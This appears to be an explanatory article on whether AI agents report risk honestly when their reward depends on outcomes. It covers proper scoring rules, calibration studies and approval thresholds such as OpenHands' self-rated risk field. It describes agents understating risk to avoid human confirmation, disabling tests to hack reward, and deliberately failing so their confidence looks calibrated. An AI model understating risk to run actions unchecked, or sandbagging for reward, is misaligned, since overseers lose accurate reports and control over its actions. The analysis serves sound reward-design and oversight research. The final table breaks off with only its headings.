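# Honesty of AI systems' self-reported risk estimates when their reward depends on outcomes

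## What is an honest risk estimate, and how can reward depend on it?

An AI system that plans and carries out work can also state how likely that work is to go wrong. Developers and users want these self-reported risk estimates because the system often knows more about the job than they do, having read the code, run the tests and chosen the plan. But much of the system's behaviour comes from training that rewarded some outputs more than others. If a low estimate leads to more reward, either directly or by permitting actions that are rewarded, training can teach the system to understate the risk.

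Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to migrate a company's customer records to a new database layout. The agent writes a plan and puts the chance of losing data at 5%. But the files it read while planning show that nobody has tested the backup and that one column holds old values that don't fit the new format. About a fifth of migrations in that condition lose records, so the agent would be right to expect a 20% chance of data loss.

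The true probability of failure or harm is *q*, and the probability that the system reports is *r*. In the migration example, *q* is 0.20 and *r* is 0.05. For success, *p* is the true chance that the migration keeps every record (0.80), and *c* is the confidence that the agent reports (0.95). If success means only that no harm happens, *p* is 1 − *q* and *c* is 1 − *r*, so either pair can be used. The pairs are no longer interchangeable when a job can fail without causing harm, for instance when the migration stops halfway and restores the old layout.

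This one migration will either lose data or not, so its "true" probability of data loss means the chance given what the agent could have known when it reported. The agent's estimate should account for the badly formatted column, but not for a disk fault that left no trace anywhere. *r* also leaves out severity, which people usually include in risk. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, but *r* is the same for a 5% chance of losing one record as for a 5% chance of losing them all.

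### Honest and wrong, or right by luck

The third quantity, besides *q* and *r*, is whatever estimate the system has internally. An agent that overlooked the bad column, estimated the risk at 5% and reported 5% made an honest mistake. An agent that internally estimated 20% but reported 5% was dishonest, though the engineer sees the same number in both cases. An agent that internally estimated 40% but reported 20% to look better was also dishonest, even though 20% was correct.

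Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) made this distinction early, in *Truthful AI*. They called a system honest if its statements match its beliefs, and truthful if they match the world. They wanted to hold AI systems to truthfulness, both because checking it requires no theory of what a system believes and because an honesty standard leaves a loophole they named strategic delusion. If a falsehood earns reward, an honest system has an incentive to believe it. Training that favours low risk figures could therefore lower the internal estimate along with the report. The migration agent would then report 5% and also believe it, in whatever sense it has beliefs.

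In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested honesty separately from accuracy in language models, the text-producing systems on which most present agents run. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and, if the answers agreed, took them as its belief. Then they gave the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as by asking it to write a press statement. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the test covers plain facts rather than probability judgments. Still, the opposite correlations indicate that accuracy and honesty are separate properties.

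### Ten migrations

A single migration cannot show whether 5% was the right estimate. The data will probably survive whether the risk is 5% or 20%, and a loss is possible at either level. Checking the estimates takes many forecasts, which can be tested separately for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 20% of the migrations given a 20% risk lose data. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank migrations that lose data above those that do not, regardless of the estimates' average level.

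Suppose three agents forecast the risk of data loss for the same ten migrations, two of which lose data. The flat agent reports the overall rate, 20%, every time. The informed agent reports 0% for five migrations and 40% for the other five, which include both losses. The optimistic agent has the same information but reports only a quarter of the risk, so it gives 0% and 10%. Its reports average 5%, although 20% of the migrations lose data.

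| Agent | Reported risk | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Informed | 0% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.81 | 0.120 |
| Optimistic | 0% on five, 10% on five | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.165 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bands of similar probability, finds the gap in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its band. Ten bands of equal width are common, as in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026). The optimistic agent put the risk at 0% for five migrations, and none of them lost data, so the gap there is zero. It put the risk at 10% for the other five, and two of them (40%) lost data, so the gap there is 0.30. The average over all ten is 0.15.

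AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that the estimates correctly rank two randomly drawn cases, one where the event happened and one where it didn't. A tie counts as half a win. The informed agent's estimate for each lost migration is 40%, which is higher than its estimates for five of the safe migrations and equal to its estimates for the other three, so its AUROC is 6.5 out of 8, or 0.81. The flat agent gives every migration the same estimate, so every pair ties and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help an engineer who has time to check only a few of the ten migrations decide which ones to check.

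The optimistic agent has the same AUROC as the informed one because dividing every risk by four doesn't change their order. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that inflates all its confidences by an equal amount. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster with 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one, which discriminates perfectly but is very badly calibrated. The paper also warns that a system that is better at the task has more information for judging its own answers, so a higher discrimination score may reflect skill at the task rather than any special skill at self-assessment.

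The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. The optimistic agent scores slightly worse than the flat one, even though only the optimistic agent can distinguish the five dangerous migrations from the rest. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its own probability.

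Ten cases are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few to show that a system reported its risk dishonestly. If every migration really carried a 5% risk, two or more losses in ten would still occur about 9% of the time.

### What the system has inside

These measures let us test whether a model's internal estimate differs from the one it reports. Sarfati and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) and predict whether its answer will turn out correct. They mainly studied an 8-billion-parameter model built to forecast world events. Its stated confidence was too high. Forecasts it gave at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true only 44% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated confidence. The difference was larger on another model,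 GLM-4.7-Flash, at 0.054 against 0.287.

The researchers fitted the probe to thousands of known outcomes, which in effect taught it the right level, so its results probably don't show that a model held an internal estimate of 70% while reporting 93%. On the forecasting model, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). For a model with calibration training on mathematics problems, a statistical correction of the stated confidence gave a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The results for GLM-4.5-Air are better evidence of a gap between internal estimate and report, because the probe also ranked answers better than the stated confidence did (0.783 against 0.691), so the activations held information about correctness that was missing from the report.

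It is less clear what the stated number reflects instead. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activations encode its stated confidence and its actual accuracy in nearly unrelated directions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model answered a question, stated its confidence, and only later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The internal state behind the stated confidence already encoded that later choice, and tracked it more closely than correctness. If that holds for agents, the migration agent's "5%" may mean something like "ready to go ahead". This complicates any definition of honesty that compares a report with *the* internal estimate, because there may be several internal quantities, and the one that drives the report may not be a probability.

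### What training does to a report

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a score, called a reward, and updating the system to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The system doesn't need to understand why an output earned its reward, or to represent reward at all.

The update also doesn't identify which part of the output deserved the credit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how an update affects traits that merely accompany reward. Let *s* measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by the covariance of ω and *s*, an equation that biologists use for natural selection. Suppose the coding agent drafts ten migration plans and eight succeed. Seven of the successes and one of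 the failures come with a low risk figure, so 80% of all plans carry one. An update that raises the share of successes to 90%, and changes nothing else, raises the share of low figures to about 84%, even though the reward didn't depend on the figures. Some of that rise is justified because more plans now succeed, but nothing in the reward limits the rise to the justified amount.

Their experiment shows how strong such a trait can become. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, put a suggested answer in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed nearly every wrong suggestion on the test questions. When they were right a quarter of the time, which is chance with four options, the effect stayed near zero. The model had half a billion parameters, and following hints is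 not the same as stating confidence, so applying this result to risk estimates is an inference.

Hitchhiking differs from reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the migration agent earns reward when all tests pass, and it disables the test that counts the records, it has hacked its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that a model can do this out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. They use "reward-seeking" only for a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. To measure it, they took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and made matched copies of each. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's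 leadership demands honesty, and taught the other the reverse. This difference in teaching had little effect on how honestly an early version behaved, but a large effect on a late version.

A deceptive report contradicts the system's own information and serves to make someone believe something false. Researchers disagree about whether deception also requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead requires that the receiver form a belief at odds with the sender's and act sensibly on it, and that the sender stand to gain. The 5% figure fits that description if the agent's own estimate was 20%, the engineer approves the migration because of the lower number, and the agent benefits from the approval. If the agent had simply misjudged the column, the figure would be an error, so even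 a definition without intent requires knowing what the system believed.

### Three arrangements

How much this matters for a given system depends on how its reward and its report are connected. They can be connected in three basic ways, and more than one can apply to the same system.

The reward may depend only on the outcome and not on the agent's risk estimate. Under this outcome-only reward, the agent earns 1 if the migration ends with every record intact and 0 otherwise, whatever estimate it gave beforehand. Because the reward does not depend on the estimate's accuracy, training can shift the estimate in whichever direction correlates with success.

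Developers can score the report against the outcome, for instance by subtracting the squared error from the reward. Reporting a 5% risk of data loss then lowers the agent's reward by about 0.90 if data are lost and by 0.0025 if they are not. Reporting the true probability maximizes expected reward only if the scoring formula is a proper scoring rule.

Reward can also depend on the report because the report determines what the system is allowed to do. Suppose the company lets the agent run any migration unsupervised if the agent puts the risk below 10%. The agent can go ahead if it reports 5%, but if it reports 20% it has to wait for an engineer, who may reject the plan, and then it loses the reward for finishing the migration. The agent can therefore expect more reward from reporting a low figure, even though the engineer needs an accurate one.

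## Which rewards make the true probability the best report?

Developers who want accurate estimates can score each one against what happens, but some natural scoring formulas teach exaggeration. The Brier score does not. Reverse its sign, so that smaller errors earn more, and let *Y* be 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that reports confidence *c* then earns −(*c* − *Y*)². That is −(1 − *c*)² if the job succeeds, which happens with probability *p*, and −*c*² if it fails. The expected reward is

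−*p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

On the right-hand side, the report *c* appears only in (*c* − *p*)², which is zero when *c* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The agent therefore earns most, on average, by reporting the true probability. The term −*p*(1 − *p*) is the average penalty due to the outcome being uncertain, and the report does not affect it. For the migration with an 80% chance of keeping every record, a report of 80% earns −0.16 on average and a report of 95% earns −0.1825.

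If the reward uses the plain distance between report and outcome instead of the squared error, it becomes 1 − |*c* − *Y*|. The expected reward is then (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*c*, a straight line in *c*, so the best report is 1 when *p* is above one half and 0 when *p* is below it. At *p* = 0.7, reporting 1 earns 0.70, while reporting the true 0.7 earns only 0.58. An agent trained on this reward would learn to report zero risk of data loss whenever the true risk was below 50%, even though its developers meant to reward accuracy.

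The logarithmic score is another proper rule. The agent earns ln *c* if the job succeeds and ln(1 − *c*) if it fails, and the expected reward again peaks at *c* = *p*. The two rules differ in how much they penalize errors about rare events. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the agent reports 0.1%. Under the Brier score, this error reduces the expected reward by less than a hundredth as much as reporting 50% when the truth is 60%. Under the logarithmic score, the reduction is about 70% as large. For rare but serious harms, the Brier score therefore gives training only a weak signal for correcting such errors. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty when something happens that the agent had called impossible, so in practice developers have to keep reports away from 0 and 1.

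Thinking of proper rules as collections of bets makes it easier to see why they work. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction. Each bet has a threshold *t*. Accepting it earns 1 if the answer is right and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) if the answer is wrong, while declining it earns nothing. The expected reward for accepting is therefore positive only if *p* is above *t*. Reporting a confidence of *c* means accepting every bet with a threshold below *c*. An agent that overstates its confidence accepts some bets that lose on average, and an agent that understates it declines some that would have gained on average.

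### Reporters who dislike risk

All of this assumes that the reporter cares only about the average reward, but people often care about risk too. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay is 100 times one minus the squared error. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 whatever happens. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain 75.

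In general, risk aversion pulls reports toward 50%, by an amount that depends on the reporter's preferences. Liu and Saona use the exponential utility −e^(−θ*z*) for a payment *z*. With this utility, payments between 0 and 1, and a risk-aversion coefficient θ of 1, an agent that puts the risk of data loss at 20% does best under the Brier rule by reporting about 28%. This distortion errs on the side of caution for risks below one half, but it understates risks above one half.

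People's attitudes to risk can affect how confident they appear. In *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2016) asked participants which of two cities was larger. One group wrote down how confident they were. The other group chose repeatedly between £10 if their answer was right and a guaranteed sum, ranging from £10 down to 50 pence. Someone who is 67% sure and wants the highest average payment should switch to the bet when the guaranteed sum falls to about £6.50. Someone who dislikes risk will keep choosing the guaranteed sum below that point, and so look less confident. The choices suggested general underconfidence, which shrank significantly but did not disappear when the researchers corrected for each person's separately measured risk attitudes.

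If the designer knows the reporter's attitude to risk, they can adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again. Liu and Saona looked for rules that don't need this knowledge because they stay proper at every level of θ. Apart from special payments for reports of complete certainty, these rules either set payments independently of the report or pay one fixed amount when the outcome reported as likelier occurs and a smaller one when it doesn't. They can reveal that data loss is less likely than not, but they can't distinguish a 5% risk from a 20% one. A better option, described in *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. A better score raises the probability of winning but not the size of the prize, so dislike of uncertain amounts no longer matters. Murad and colleagues caution that this can still fail for people who distort probabilities.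 Savage raised the issue of risk aversion in 1971, but most of the later literature leaves it out, according to *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016).

The human results can't be assumed to hold for AI systems. Basic reinforcement learning pushes a model toward higher average reward, which is the case the Brier derivation covers. But the training algorithm may transform the rewards before using them, and this can make a proper rule improper. One common algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards among several answers to the same question. Tan and colleagues switched this step off because earlier work had found that it biases confidence.

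### Honest but uninformed

A proper rule makes it worthwhile for an agent to report what it believes, but not necessarily to find out more. In the earlier example, the flat agent gave all ten migrations the overall risk of 20%, while the informed agent had found out that five carried no risk and five carried 40%. Their Brier scores were 0.160 and 0.120, so investigating added 0.04 to the reward. If reading the files lowers the reward by more than that, for instance because the developers penalize long runs, the agent does better to skip the files and honestly report 20%.

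Liu and Saona asked which rule gives the strongest incentive to investigate when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. With two possible outcomes, they found an optimal rule that treats all reports above the prior probability (here 20%) the same, and likewise all reports below it. For a risk-neutral agent, one rule of this shape pays 1 if the agent reported more than 20% and data are lost, 0.25 if it reported 20% or less and the data survive, and nothing otherwise. An uninformed agent earns 0.20 on average and an informed one 0.325, so the investigation is worth 0.125, three times as much as under the Brier score. But the agent has no reason to distinguish a 25% risk from a 90% one, since both reports pay the same. A designer may have to choose between a stronger incentive to investigate and an incentive to report exact figures.

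### Failing on purpose

The derivation of the Brier rule treated *p* as fixed. An agent that does the work itself can change *p*, so rewarding it for accurate forecasts also rewards it for making the outcome predictable.

If the reward is only the Brier score, an agent that makes a real attempt with success probability *p* = 0.7 and reports that probability earns −0.21 on average. An agent that writes nonsense and reports zero confidence earns 0, because it is certain to fail and its forecast is therefore perfect. The migration agent could do the same by reporting a 100% risk of data loss and then deleting the records. Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking.

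Developers can prevent it by also rewarding success. If success adds 1 to the reward, the expected reward becomes *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². An honest report (*c* = *p*) makes this *p*², which is 0.49 at *p* = 0.7 and rises as the chance of success improves. RLCR, a method for training models to state calibrated confidence, uses this reward.

However, putting too much weight on the Brier score can make giving up more rewarding than trying. If the Brier score counts double, an honest attempt earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which equals *p*(2*p* − 1) and is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. An agent with a 30% chance of success would lose 0.12 on average by trying, so it would do better to give up and earn 0. More generally, if the Brier score has weight *k*, giving up earns more than an honest attempt whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*. The largest weight at which this never happens is 1.

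| Reward | Expected reward for an honest attempt | At *p* = 0.3 | At *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −*p*(1 − *p*) | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Success plus Brier score | *p*² | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Success plus double Brier score | *p*(2*p* − 1) | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Success plus logarithmic score | *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | −0.31 | 0.09 |

Giving up and reporting no confidence earns 0, or arbitrarily close to it, under all four rewards. With the logarithmic score, it beats an honest attempt whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

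Training moves a model in small steps, so it also matters whether small improvements raise or lower the reward from where the model starts. Under the double Brier score, the reward for honest reporting falls until *p* reaches 0.25 and rises after that. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would get the most reward by giving up entirely, but small improvements would also raise its reward. If it succeeds only 15% of the time, small steps toward failure raise its reward instead.

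### Tan and colleagues' theorem

To describe which rewards are safe from this problem, Tan and colleagues write *f*(*c*) for the reward when the model is right at confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) for the reward when it is wrong. A model with success probability *p* that reports *c* expects

*E*(*c*, *p*) = *p f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*c*)

They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions. Interpretability requires the reward for a right answer, *f*, to rise with the reported confidence and the reward for a wrong answer, *g*, to fall. Proper scoring requires the expected reward, *E*(*c*, *p*), to be highest only when the reported confidence *c* equals the true probability *p*. Best effort requires an honest model's expected reward, *E*(*p*, *p*), to rise with *p*. Weaker versions of the conditions allow ties. Plain reward for correctness meets only the weaker versions, because it doesn't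 depend on the reported confidence.

Their Theorem 1 turns the conditions into something one can check directly. Assuming that *f* and *g* are smooth, a reward is non-hackable over the whole range from 0 to 1 if

*f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c* = *h*(*c*), with *h*(*c*) < 0 and *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0)

Here *f*′ and *g*′ are the slopes of the two functions, and *f*(0) and *g*(0) are the values they approach as confidence goes to zero.

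The equation with *h* comes from proper scoring. As the model raises its report *c*, its expected reward changes at the rate *p f*′(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*c*). For *p* to be the best report, this rate must be zero at *c* = *p* for every *p*, and rearranging that condition gives the equation. Using the equation, the rate simplifies to (*c* − *p*)*h*(*c*). Because *h* is negative, the expected reward rises as the report approaches *p* from below and falls once the report passes *p*. For the Brier score, *h* is −2 everywhere.

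Comparing *f*(0) with *g*(0) shows whether the reward encourages effort. An honest model's expected reward changes at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*) as *p* rises, so effort to raise *p* increases the expected reward as long as the model receives more for being right than for being wrong at the same confidence. Since *f* rises and *g* falls with confidence, this gap is smallest at zero, so it is enough to check that a model reporting zero confidence would receive at least as much for being right as for being wrong.

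The Brier score alone fails this check, because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer makes both 0, which just passes. Doubling the Brier score while keeping that reward returns the right answer to −1, so the check fails again. The logarithmic score fails at any weight, because ln *c* falls without limit as *c* approaches 0, but it can pass if reported confidence has a minimum. In Tan and colleagues' set-up, the minimum was 1/202, and the logarithmic score at a weight of about 0.19 passed for every confidence the model could report.

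### What the models learned

Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training small language models to answer questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. They ran the full set of experiments on Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) and smaller sets on Qwen 3 (4 billion) and Gemma 4 E2B. The questions came from two mathematics collections, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and from HotpotQA, which supplies ten passages with each question, only two of them relevant to the answer. For a version called HotpotQA-Modified, the researchers removed two passages from every question. Easy questions lost two irrelevant passages, medium questions lost one relevant and one irrelevant, and hard questions lost both relevant ones, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

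When the reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, every model's accuracy fell to 1% or less on every dataset. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 answered about 0.01% of questions correctly, compared with 67% when the researchers rewarded only correctness. Its expected calibration error was still nearly perfect, at 0.005, because it reported almost no confidence and was almost always wrong. By the end of such runs, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

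The double Brier score had a more selective effect. This is the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA-Modified:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Success plus Brier score | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Success plus double Brier score | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Success plus logarithmic score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |

As the theory predicts, the relative loss was greatest where success was least likely, and the logarithmic score, which has a higher threshold for giving up, caused a larger loss. Accuracy hardly changed under the single-weighted Brier score.

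The usual measures of self-assessment would not have revealed the problem. Doubling the weight on the Brier score in the reward improved the model's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.89, its expected calibration error from 0.064 to 0.041 and its Brier score from 0.204 to 0.119, but accuracy fell from 42% to 29%. A model that fails on purpose can assign low confidence to its deliberately wrong answers, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well. Training a system to assess itself therefore requires tracking its success rate as well as its calibration.

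However, an incentive to fail did not always lead to failure. On BigMath, the double Brier score left Qwen 2.5's accuracy almost unchanged, even on the hard questions (0.319 against 0.323), where the average chance of success was well below one half. On DeepMath-103K, the same reward drove the model to near-zero accuracy, including on easy questions that it could learn to answer more than half the time. Starting accuracy may explain part of the difference. When reinforcement learning began, Qwen 2.5 answered 25% of the BigMath questions correctly but only 16% of the DeepMath questions, a rate low enough that a small drop in accuracy increases the reward. Qwen 3 started at 33% on DeepMath and did not collapse. But Qwen 2.5 started at only 8% on BigMath's hard questions, and its accuracy there did not collapse either. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hackable rewards lead to hacking.

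Some of the apparent giving up may also be legitimate. On the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, Qwen 3 declined to answer 6% of the time after training on correctness alone, 25% with the single-weighted Brier score and 53% with the double-weighted one, as judged by another language model. The passages with the answer were missing, so "not enough information" is a fair reply to many of these questions. But accuracy on them fell from 21% to 19% and then to 14%, so the model was also declining questions it could have answered.

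### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

Proper rewards can differ in how much they penalize overstated and understated confidence. Under the Brier score, overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 20 points. Tan and colleagues say that a reward has an overconfidence bias if overstating lowers the expected reward less than understating by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if it lowers it more. They order a family of rewards from the overconfident end to the underconfident end: reward for correctness alone, which doesn't depend on the reported confidence; Overconfidence-*k*; the single-weighted Brier reward, in the middle; Underconfidence-*k*; and the Brier-log hybrid, where *f*(*c*) = *c* and *g*(*c*) = *c* + ln(1 − *c*). Under the hybrid, a model with a true 70% chance loses 0.13 on average by reporting 90% and 0.05 by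 reporting 50%. Under the Brier reward, it loses 0.04 in both cases.

Every reward in the family except correctness alone still makes the true probability the best report, so this asymmetry need not bias a model. Even a model that is unsure of its own *p* does best to report the average of the values it considers possible, because the expected reward is linear in *p*. The asymmetry matters if the model's reports are imprecise and scatter around its best estimate. The model then gets a higher expected reward by shifting its reports away from the side where errors lose more reward.

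The table gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, after training. Positive numbers mean overconfidence, and HQA-M stands for HotpotQA-Modified.

| Reward | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, HQA-M | Qwen 3, HQA-M | Gemma 4, HQA-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 55 | 38 | 59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 4 | 1 | 21 | 9 |
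| Overconfidence-1 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Success plus Brier score | 2 | 6 | 15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | 5 | 18 | 2 |

Most of the overconfidence disappears at the top of the table, once a reward noticeably penalizes miscalibration. The remaining rewards are only loosely ordered. Overconfidence-1000 is proper, but its penalty for overstating a 70% chance by 20 points is only about 0.004, a tenth of the Brier penalty, and models trained on it stayed very overconfident. Even the hybrid left Qwen 3 overconfident by 18 points. So the choice of reward within the family seems to do little to make a model cautious.

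Caution can also lower accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen 2.5 reached 42% accuracy with the correctness reward alone, 41% with the Brier reward and 26% with the hybrid. The hybrid is non-hackable, so the model never gained by failing, but it also gained little by improving on hard questions. At a 10% chance of success, a small improvement raises the expected reward about a tenth as much under the hybrid as under correctness alone, which may be too weak a training signal.

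Good average calibration can also hide errors on particular kinds of questions. With the Brier reward, Qwen 2.5 was only 2 points overconfident on BigMath overall, but 19 points overconfident on hard questions and 9 points underconfident on easy ones. Murad and colleagues found the same pattern in the people who simply wrote down their confidence. A proper reward trains a model to use the information it has. If the model can't tell how hard a question is, its estimate falls between the right figures for easy and hard questions, so it understates the risk on hard ones.

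### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers a model that gives one answer, which the grader marks right or wrong. Agents' jobs often end somewhere in between, as when the migration stops halfway and restores the old layout. Anyone designing a reward for agents would have to decide how much such an ending is worth and which probability the agent should report.

A proper reward makes the true probability the best report only if the grader records outcomes correctly, because training can only match reports to the recorded outcomes. Suppose automatic tests decide whether a migration succeeded, and they miss half of all data losses. A migration with a 20% risk of data loss then fails the tests 10% of the time, so a report of 10% earns the highest expected reward. The reward is still proper, and the model is well calibrated by every measure that relies on those tests, but the engineer gets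 an estimate that is half the true risk.

Finally, the report must not affect any decision. In these experiments, the model gave its answer and its confidence together, and the confidence affected only the score. Under an approval rule, such as the company's 10% limit for unsupervised migrations, the report also affects whether the job runs. A job that never runs has no outcome to score and earns no reward for success, so the functions *f* and *g* then cover only part of what the agent stands to gain.

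## What happens when the estimate decides whether the system may go ahead?

In OpenHands, a toolkit for building coding agents, the model that does the work can also rate the risk of each action, and the rating determines whether a person must approve the action first. The toolkit adds a required risk field to every tool that can change something, and the model fills it in when it calls the tool. Under the default policy, actions rated HIGH or UNKNOWN wait for a person's confirmation, while those rated LOW or MEDIUM run immediately. The migration agent can therefore run the command that rewrites the customer records without anyone checking it if it rates the command MEDIUM instead of HIGH.

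The OpenHands documentation is inconsistent about which model rates the actions. The architecture page describes the rating as part of the acting model's own output, with no further model call. The developer guide also says that the model can rate its actions as it generates them, but then lists "a separate LLM" among the analyzer's features. The architecture page is probably the better guide to the built-in analyzer because it explains the mechanism step by step. Developers who want an independent rating can write their own analyzer, or add one that uses no model and compares actions with patterns of known dangerous commands.

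They can also combine several analyzers, in which case the toolkit acts on the worst rating. If the pattern matcher returns HIGH and the model returns LOW, the action needs confirmation. The acting model can raise the overall rating but can't lower it below what another analyzer returned. This helps only with dangers the other analyzers can recognize. A pattern matcher can detect a command that erases a disk, but only a system that has read the files could detect the untested backup or the badly formatted column.

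OpenHands runs models trained by other companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and its confirmation rule isn't evidence that those models understate risk. But a developer could train an agent under a similar rule and reward it for finished jobs, and the agent would then gain from rating risk as low.

### Why a lower figure pays

Suppose the company approves a migration whenever the reported risk *r* is at or below a limit *t*. Approval adds *B* to the agent's reward. The developers also score the report with a proper scoring rule, so that misreporting a true risk *q* lowers the agent's reward by *L*(*r* − *q*)² on average. Assume for now that they can score every report, including those on migrations that the company refused.

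If *q* is above the limit, an honest report leads to refusal and earns the agent nothing. The cheapest report that gets approval is *t* itself, which earns

*B* − *L*(*q* − *t*)²

The agent gains by understating the risk whenever the true risk *q* is less than √(*B*/*L*) above the limit *t*. With *B* = 0.04, *L* = 1 and *t* = 0.2, the square root is 0.2, so the agent does best to report every true risk between 20% and 40% as 20%. For a migration with a 30% risk, understating it reduces the agent's expected reward by 0.01, while approval adds 0.04. Above 40%, the penalty is larger than the reward for approval, so the agent reports the truth.

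Raising the penalty shrinks the range of understated risks slowly, because the width of the range depends on the square root of the penalty. If the developers make the penalty four times as heavy, the range shrinks by half, to risks between 20% and 30%.

The company might try to blunt the incentive by making approval less abrupt. Let *a*(*r*) be the probability of approval after a report of *r*, falling as *r* rises. The agent's expected reward is *B a*(*r*) − *L*(*r* − *q*)². Setting the slope of this expression to zero shows that, where the approval probability changes smoothly, the best report understates the risk by

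*q* − *r* = *B*|*a*′(*r*)|/(2*L*)

Here *a*′(*r*) is the slope of the approval probability. If the company draws its limit at random between 10% and 30% after receiving the report, each additional point of reported risk in that range makes approval five percentage points less likely. The slope is then −5, and the understatement is 0.04 × 5/2, or 10 points. An agent facing a 30% risk reports 20% and gets approval half the time. The largest understatement is half what it was under the fixed limit, but the agent now also understates the risk of some migrations that it would have reported honestly. For example, it reports a 15% risk as 10%, because 10% guarantees approval.

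If the company refuses a migration, it may never run, and then there is no outcome to score the estimate against. Suppose the agent receives a penalty equal to the squared error, (*r* − *Y*)², only when the company approves the plan, with *Y* now equal to 1 if data are lost. An honest report still incurs an average penalty of *q*(1 − *q*), the part of the Brier penalty that the report can't change. But the agent can avoid that penalty by getting the plan refused.

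For a migration with a true risk of 10%, approval adds 0.04 to the agent's reward and the average penalty is 0.09, so the agent gets a higher reward by reporting more than 20% and having the plan refused. With these numbers, approval would benefit the agent only when the risk is below about 4%.

A small change in the scoring reverses the bias. If the developers give a bonus of one minus the squared error, again only for approved plans, approval always brings a positive reward. Even an agent certain to lose data expects a reward of 0.40 from reporting 20%, and zero from reporting truthfully. If the developers score every report, adding 1 to the score does not change which report earns the most. The table shows the most rewarding report under each design, with *B* = 0.04 and *L* = 1.

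| True risk | Fixed limit of 20%, all reports scored | Random limit of 10–30%, all reports scored | Fixed limit of 20%, penalty on approved plans only | Fixed limit of 20%, bonus on approved plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
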